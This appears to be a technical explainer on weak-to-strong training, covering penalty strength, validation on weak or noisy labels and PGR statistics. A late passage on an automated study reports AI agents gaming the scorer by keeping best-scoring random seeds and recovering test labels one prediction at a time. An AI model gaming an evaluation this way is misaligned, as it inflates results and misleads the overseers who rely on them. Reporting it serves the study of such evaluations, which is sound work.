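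On harmless tasks, the KL penalty prevented the model from learning algebra in which the operator symbols had swapped meanings. The penalized model got at most 1% of these problems right, compared with 30% to 38% without the penalty. On questions in Faroese, it did slightly better than the unpenalized model (44.6% against 41.6%).

A KL penalty mainly blocks answers to which the original model assigns low probability, whether they are right or wrong. It should therefore protect a strong student from labels that contradict what it has already learned. It would do little against an error that the student already shares with its supervisor, and it could stop the student from learning something new and surprising.

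Feng and colleagues' third setting suggests that whether a stronger penalty increases or reduces the bias a student takes on depends on how strong the penalty already is. They trained students on pairs of better and worse answers, selected because a teacher that loves owls would favour the better ones. They used direct preference optimization, whose coefficient β (beta) acts as the strength of a KL penalty. At β = 0.02, the students either barely acquired the preference for owls or lost coherence. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 increased the share of their stories that featured owls. At 0.64, some or all of that increase disappeared, while the students kept getting better at predicting the preferred answer in new pairs.

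A penalty on the weights may favour the broad behaviour that a KL penalty suppresses. According to Kaczér and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model needs a smaller weight change to become harmful in general than to become harmful on only one subject. Soligo and colleagues also found that a KL penalty can keep the harm narrow, but that the harm spreads after a little more training without the penalty.

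## Choosing the penalty strength without true labels

A penalty can help at one strength, do nothing at another and hurt at a third, so a developer has to choose the strength, λ, well. Developers usually train a model at each of several strengths and keep the one that does best on held-out labels. In weak-to-strong training, the held-out labels also come from the weak supervisor, so the student that best copies the supervisor gets the best score.

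### Validating on weak labels

The linear example with equal variances shows the problem. The true weight vector has squared length 1, the supervisor's error has squared length 0.5, and the student's weights are $w_t/(1+\lambda)$. On new inputs, the student's average squared difference from the weak labels is

$$\lVert w_s-w_t\rVert^2=\left(\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)^2\lVert w_t\rVert^2, \qquad \lVert w_t\rVert^2=1.5$$

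| λ | Error against weak labels | Error against true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.060 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.960 | 0.660 |

Validation against the weak labels selects λ = 0, although the true error is lowest at λ = 0.5. Validating on new inputs doesn't help, because the supervisor makes the same mistake on them. In the example with 50 spurious low-variance directions, a λ of 0.1 removes almost all of the supervisor's mistake, cutting the true error from 0.5 to 0.012. But it would be rejected in validation, because it raises the error against the weak labels from 0 to 0.42.

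This also holds with few training examples in the equal-variance model that Moniri and Hassani analyse. The student's expected distance from its supervisor grows with λ at any sample size, so validating on the supervisor's labels leads to choosing λ = 0, even when the student outperforms the supervisor only for λ between about 0.05 and 0.78.

This preference for weak penalties is harmless, or even useful, when the supervisor's errors are in high-variance directions and any penalty would lower accuracy. But the developer can't tell from the weak labels which case applies.

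In the original weak-to-strong experiments, using weak labels instead of true ones to decide when to stop training lowered PGR by about 10 points on language tasks. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found a larger failure in ordinary weakly supervised learning, where the labels come from imperfect sources such as hand-written rules. Every method tested outperformed the weak labels when the validation set was clean, but barely did so when it was weakly labelled. The models selected on weakly labelled validation data were no better than models with random settings.

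### Why it works against random errors

Weak validation can catch a student that memorises random errors, because the random errors in the validation set are different ones. Suppose chance flips a share ε of the labels in a yes/no task. A model's accuracy on the flipped labels is then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\times\text{true accuracy}$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 66% on them, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 62%. The better model still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 4.

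*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for any number of classes. If the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class, and the right label is the most common one in every class, then a perfect classifier also has the highest accuracy on noisy labels. The paper also calculates that with 1,000 noisy validation labels, there is a 99% probability that a given model's accuracy on the noisy distribution is at most 4.8 points below its measured accuracy. In the example with 30% of labels flipped, 4.8 points of noisy accuracy correspond to 12 points of true accuracy, so noisy validation needs many more labels than clean validation.

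Medical images provide a practical test. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, trained networks to recognise nine types of tissue. They compared the epoch with the best true test accuracy, the epoch that noisy validation selected, and the average of the last few epochs. These are the results for plain training:

| Wrong labels | Best epoch | Chosen by noisy validation | Last epochs |
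|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, random | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| 50%, input-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| 90%, random | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| 90%, input-dependent | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

At 50% noise, choosing the penalty strength by validation on noisy labels gave nearly the best achievable accuracy, even when the errors depended on the input. At 90% noise, this method was useless, though even the best penalty strength would have given a poor model.

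The input-dependent errors in this experiment are still easier to handle than a weak supervisor's. Another network's predictions determined which wrong label an image was likely to get, but which images got wrong labels was largely random. A weak supervisor that misreads negations, by contrast, gets the same kind of question wrong every time. Even with the experiment's milder errors, two of the ten specialised methods in the benchmark lost 10 to 11 points at 50% noise when Ma and colleagues used noisy validation to choose the epoch.

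Input-dependent errors can also reverse the ranking of two models that differ in weight decay. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) compared two image classifiers, one deliberately trained with less regularization. About 40% of the validation labels were wrong, in ways that depended on the image. The less regularized model scored slightly higher on these labels (46.5% against 45.9%), but its true accuracy was lower (65.8% against 69.9%). The team then relabelled the images that looked most suspicious. The two models were nearly tied once 5,000 of the 50,000 images had been relabelled, and the better model led by 0.6 points after 10,000. The models also differed in training method and starting weights, so weight decay may not explain the whole difference between them.

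### How many true labels it takes

A small trusted set avoids the problem of copied errors, but its measurements are noisy. If a model has accuracy p, the standard error of its measured accuracy on n random questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives the results for a student that is right 75% of the time, and converts them to PGR as if the accuracies of the supervisor and the ceiling were known exactly:

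| Trusted labels | Standard error of accuracy | Of PGR, 5-point gap | Of PGR, 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 points | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 0.27 | 0.14 |

With 100 labels, a developer could notice that a penalty has ruined the student, but not that it has improved accuracy by two points.

Comparing two students on the same questions is more precise. Suppose they disagree on 10% of yes/no questions and one is 2 points more accurate. On 1,000 questions, they disagree on about 100, and the better student is right on about 60 of those. The standard error of the difference is 1 point, so the lead is barely detectable. Only the disagreements affect the comparison, so a developer can run both students on 1,000 unlabelled questions and get true labels for just the 100 or so on which they disagree.

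This saving depends on someone being able to answer the disputed questions, which are probably harder than average. If the supervisors are people who know less than the student, they may be unable to judge those questions.

Trying more strengths need not require many more true labels, because students trained at neighbouring strengths make similar predictions. Li and Cai simulated deciding whether each of several students beat its own supervisor, with at most a 10% chance of any mistake. When the comparisons were identical, 100 to 110 true labels were enough for 2 to 256 of them. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed grew from 175 to 749 over the same range.

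A random trusted set can miss rare errors. If the supervisor misunderstands a type of question that makes up 1% of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 random questions include none of that type. The validation score then doesn't measure whether a penalty fixes the mistake.

The trusted labels could also serve as training data. According to *Losses over Labels* (2022), a standard weak-supervision benchmark sets aside 10% of its data for validation, which is often enough to train a supervised model. With only 10 to 100 validation labels per class, the paper's method still did about as well as its competitors or better. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak supervision as useful only if it clearly beats a model trained directly on the validation labels. By the same standard, a model whose penalty was tuned on true labels should clearly beat one trained directly on those labels.

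### PGR as a tuning target

PGR magnifies measurement error because it divides by the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling's. With a 5-point gap, a 1-point error in the student's accuracy moves PGR by 0.2. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the three gaps are between 9.6 and 11 points, so the same error moves PGR by about 0.1. A developer would need 30,000 test questions to measure PGR with a standard error of 0.05 when the gap is 5 points and the student is right 75% of the time.

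Errors in the supervisor's and ceiling's scores also affect PGR. If the student is halfway across a 5-point gap between the two and the ceiling's measured accuracy is 1 point too low, PGR comes out as 0.63 instead of 0.5.

On a single dataset, the supervisor and ceiling are the same for every λ, so PGR ranks the students exactly as accuracy does. But when a developer averages PGR over several datasets, those with the smallest gaps between supervisor and ceiling have the noisiest scores, and they can determine which λ gets the highest average.

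Picking the best of many noisy scores also biases the estimate upward. If ten students are equally good and each measurement has an independent standard error of 1 point, the highest score is on average about 1.5 points too high. With a 5-point gap between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, this error inflates PGR by about 0.3. A fair estimate requires a second test set that was not used to choose the student.

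### Choosing λ on easier tasks

Developers who can't check answers to hard questions may be able to check easier ones and tune λ on those. The resulting penalty may be too weak for the hard questions, because a supervisor usually makes fewer mistakes on easy ones, and in the equal-variance example the best λ equals the supervisor's squared error. Suppose that error is 0.1 on the easy task and 0.5 on the hard one. Tuning on the easy task gives λ = 0.1, which lowers the student's error on the hard task from 0.5 to 0.42. This is about half of the possible reduction, since the best strength would have lowered the error to 0.333.

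For a distance penalty, a λ chosen on easy questions could be too large or too small for harder ones. The best λ is the supervisor's squared error divided by the pretrained student's. Both errors are probably smaller on easy questions, so their ratio could be higher or lower there.

No published study seems to have tuned a weight penalty on easy questions and then tested it on hard ones. The chosen strength may not carry over, since a developer who tuned the confidence loss only on small students would have set it too low for large ones.

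### Choosing λ by disagreement

Measuring how often the student disagrees with its supervisor requires no true labels. A perfect student would disagree exactly as often as the supervisor is wrong. If the developer has an estimate of the supervisor's error rate, it seems reasonable to raise λ until disagreement reaches that rate.

In the equal-variance example, this rule gives λ = 1.37 and an error of 0.42, between the supervisor's 0.5 and the best possible 0.333. The rule fails when the supervisor's error is in a high-variance direction. In the earlier example of that kind, it chooses a λ of about 0.59, and the student's accuracy falls from 80% to 64% because the student disagrees with its supervisor by the right amount but mostly on examples the supervisor had labeled correctly.

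The theoretical case for using disagreement rests on the projection argument, but a ridge penalty does not always meet that argument's conditions. Li and Cai warn that ignoring this can turn an apparent gain into a loss. In the equal-variance example, disagreement keeps growing with λ, but the gain peaks at λ = 0.5 and is gone by λ = 2.

Adding more supervisors doesn't solve the problem either. Comparing them reveals where their errors differ, but not the errors they all share.

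### Borrowing λ from another dataset

A penalty strength tuned on a dataset with true labels carries over to a new dataset if the two are similar in their errors, spread of variances and amount of data. It can do harm if any of these differs. In Moniri and Hassani's model with 500 features, 2,000 examples per model and an unpenalized supervisor, the best student penalty is about 0.23 when the label noise has variance 1. By their formulas, if the noise variance on a new dataset is 0.1, any penalty above about 0.04 makes the student worse than its supervisor. A penalty of 0.23 gives the student an error of 0.079, more than double the supervisor's 0.033.

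### Settings that change the effect of λ

Even on one dataset, a strength is only meaningful together with the other training settings:

- The learning rate and the number of steps determine how far the penalty can act, as in the AdamW example with 1,000 steps.
- The size of the dataset changes the number of steps in an epoch. If the training loss is a sum over examples instead of an average, doubling the data also halves the weight of the penalty relative to the labels.
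- LoRA's rank r and scaling factor α change how much the penalty charges for a given change in the model.

For a linear student that starts at zero, a short formula combines the penalty with the training time t (the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps). In a direction of variance s, the student learns the share

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-(s+\lambda)t}\right)$$

of the supervisor's weight. For a direction of variance 0.01, this gives:

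| Training time t | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 9.1% |

A λ of 0.01 has almost no effect in the short training run but halves what the student learns in the long one. If a developer tunes λ in short trial runs and then trains for longer, the same λ will have a stronger effect than it did in the trials.

The amount of data can also decide whether the student needs restraining at all, as Oh and colleagues found with early stopping.

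For LoRA, suppose the training loss includes the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2)$ on the adapter's two matrices. The smallest penalty that allows a total weight change $\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ is

$$\lambda\,\frac{r}{\alpha}\times(\text{sum of the singular values of }\Delta W)$$

Raising the rank from 8 to 64 with α fixed makes the penalty on the same weight change eight times as large. The penalty stays the same if α grows in proportion to the rank. The best learning rate can also vary with rank, and in the work on subliminal learning, tuning it separately for each rank changed which ranks transferred a preference most strongly.

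Testing every combination of five values each for λ, the learning rate and the number of steps takes 125 training runs, before repeating any with a different random seed.

### Tuning against true scores: Anthropic's automated study

In the study by Wen and colleagues, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base on chat-preference data. Two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked.

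The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 shows how much room there was for improvement on this dataset, but not how much true labels help with tuning, because the agents also invented new methods. It also shows how aggressively a search will exploit access to true scores. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the PGR changed. Limiting submissions prevented this only when the limit was very strict, around ten in hundreds of hours.

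The methods performed less consistently on other data. Anthropic's summary *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. The researchers had retuned both methods' settings for the new tasks, so reusing a penalty strength without retuning would be a harder test.

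The production test used Claude Sonnet 4 and only one of the agents' top methods, and its half-point gain was within the noise. Anthropic's summary and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe this method as the agents' most effective. The research post identifies it as a different method, which estimates how likely each weak label is to be right and reached a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment.

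The study contains little evidence about weight regularizers. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, including self-training, data filtering and changes to the loss function, with no separate entry for weight penalties or dropout. The agents may still have tried some under "loss function" or "other". The closest published example trains first on the labels the supervisor is most confident about, then on all of them at half the learning rate. A code comment calls the smaller steps a "trust region", meaning a limit on how far the weights can move. The method reached a PGR of 0.68, but the post doesn't separate the effect of the smaller steps from the effect of the data order.
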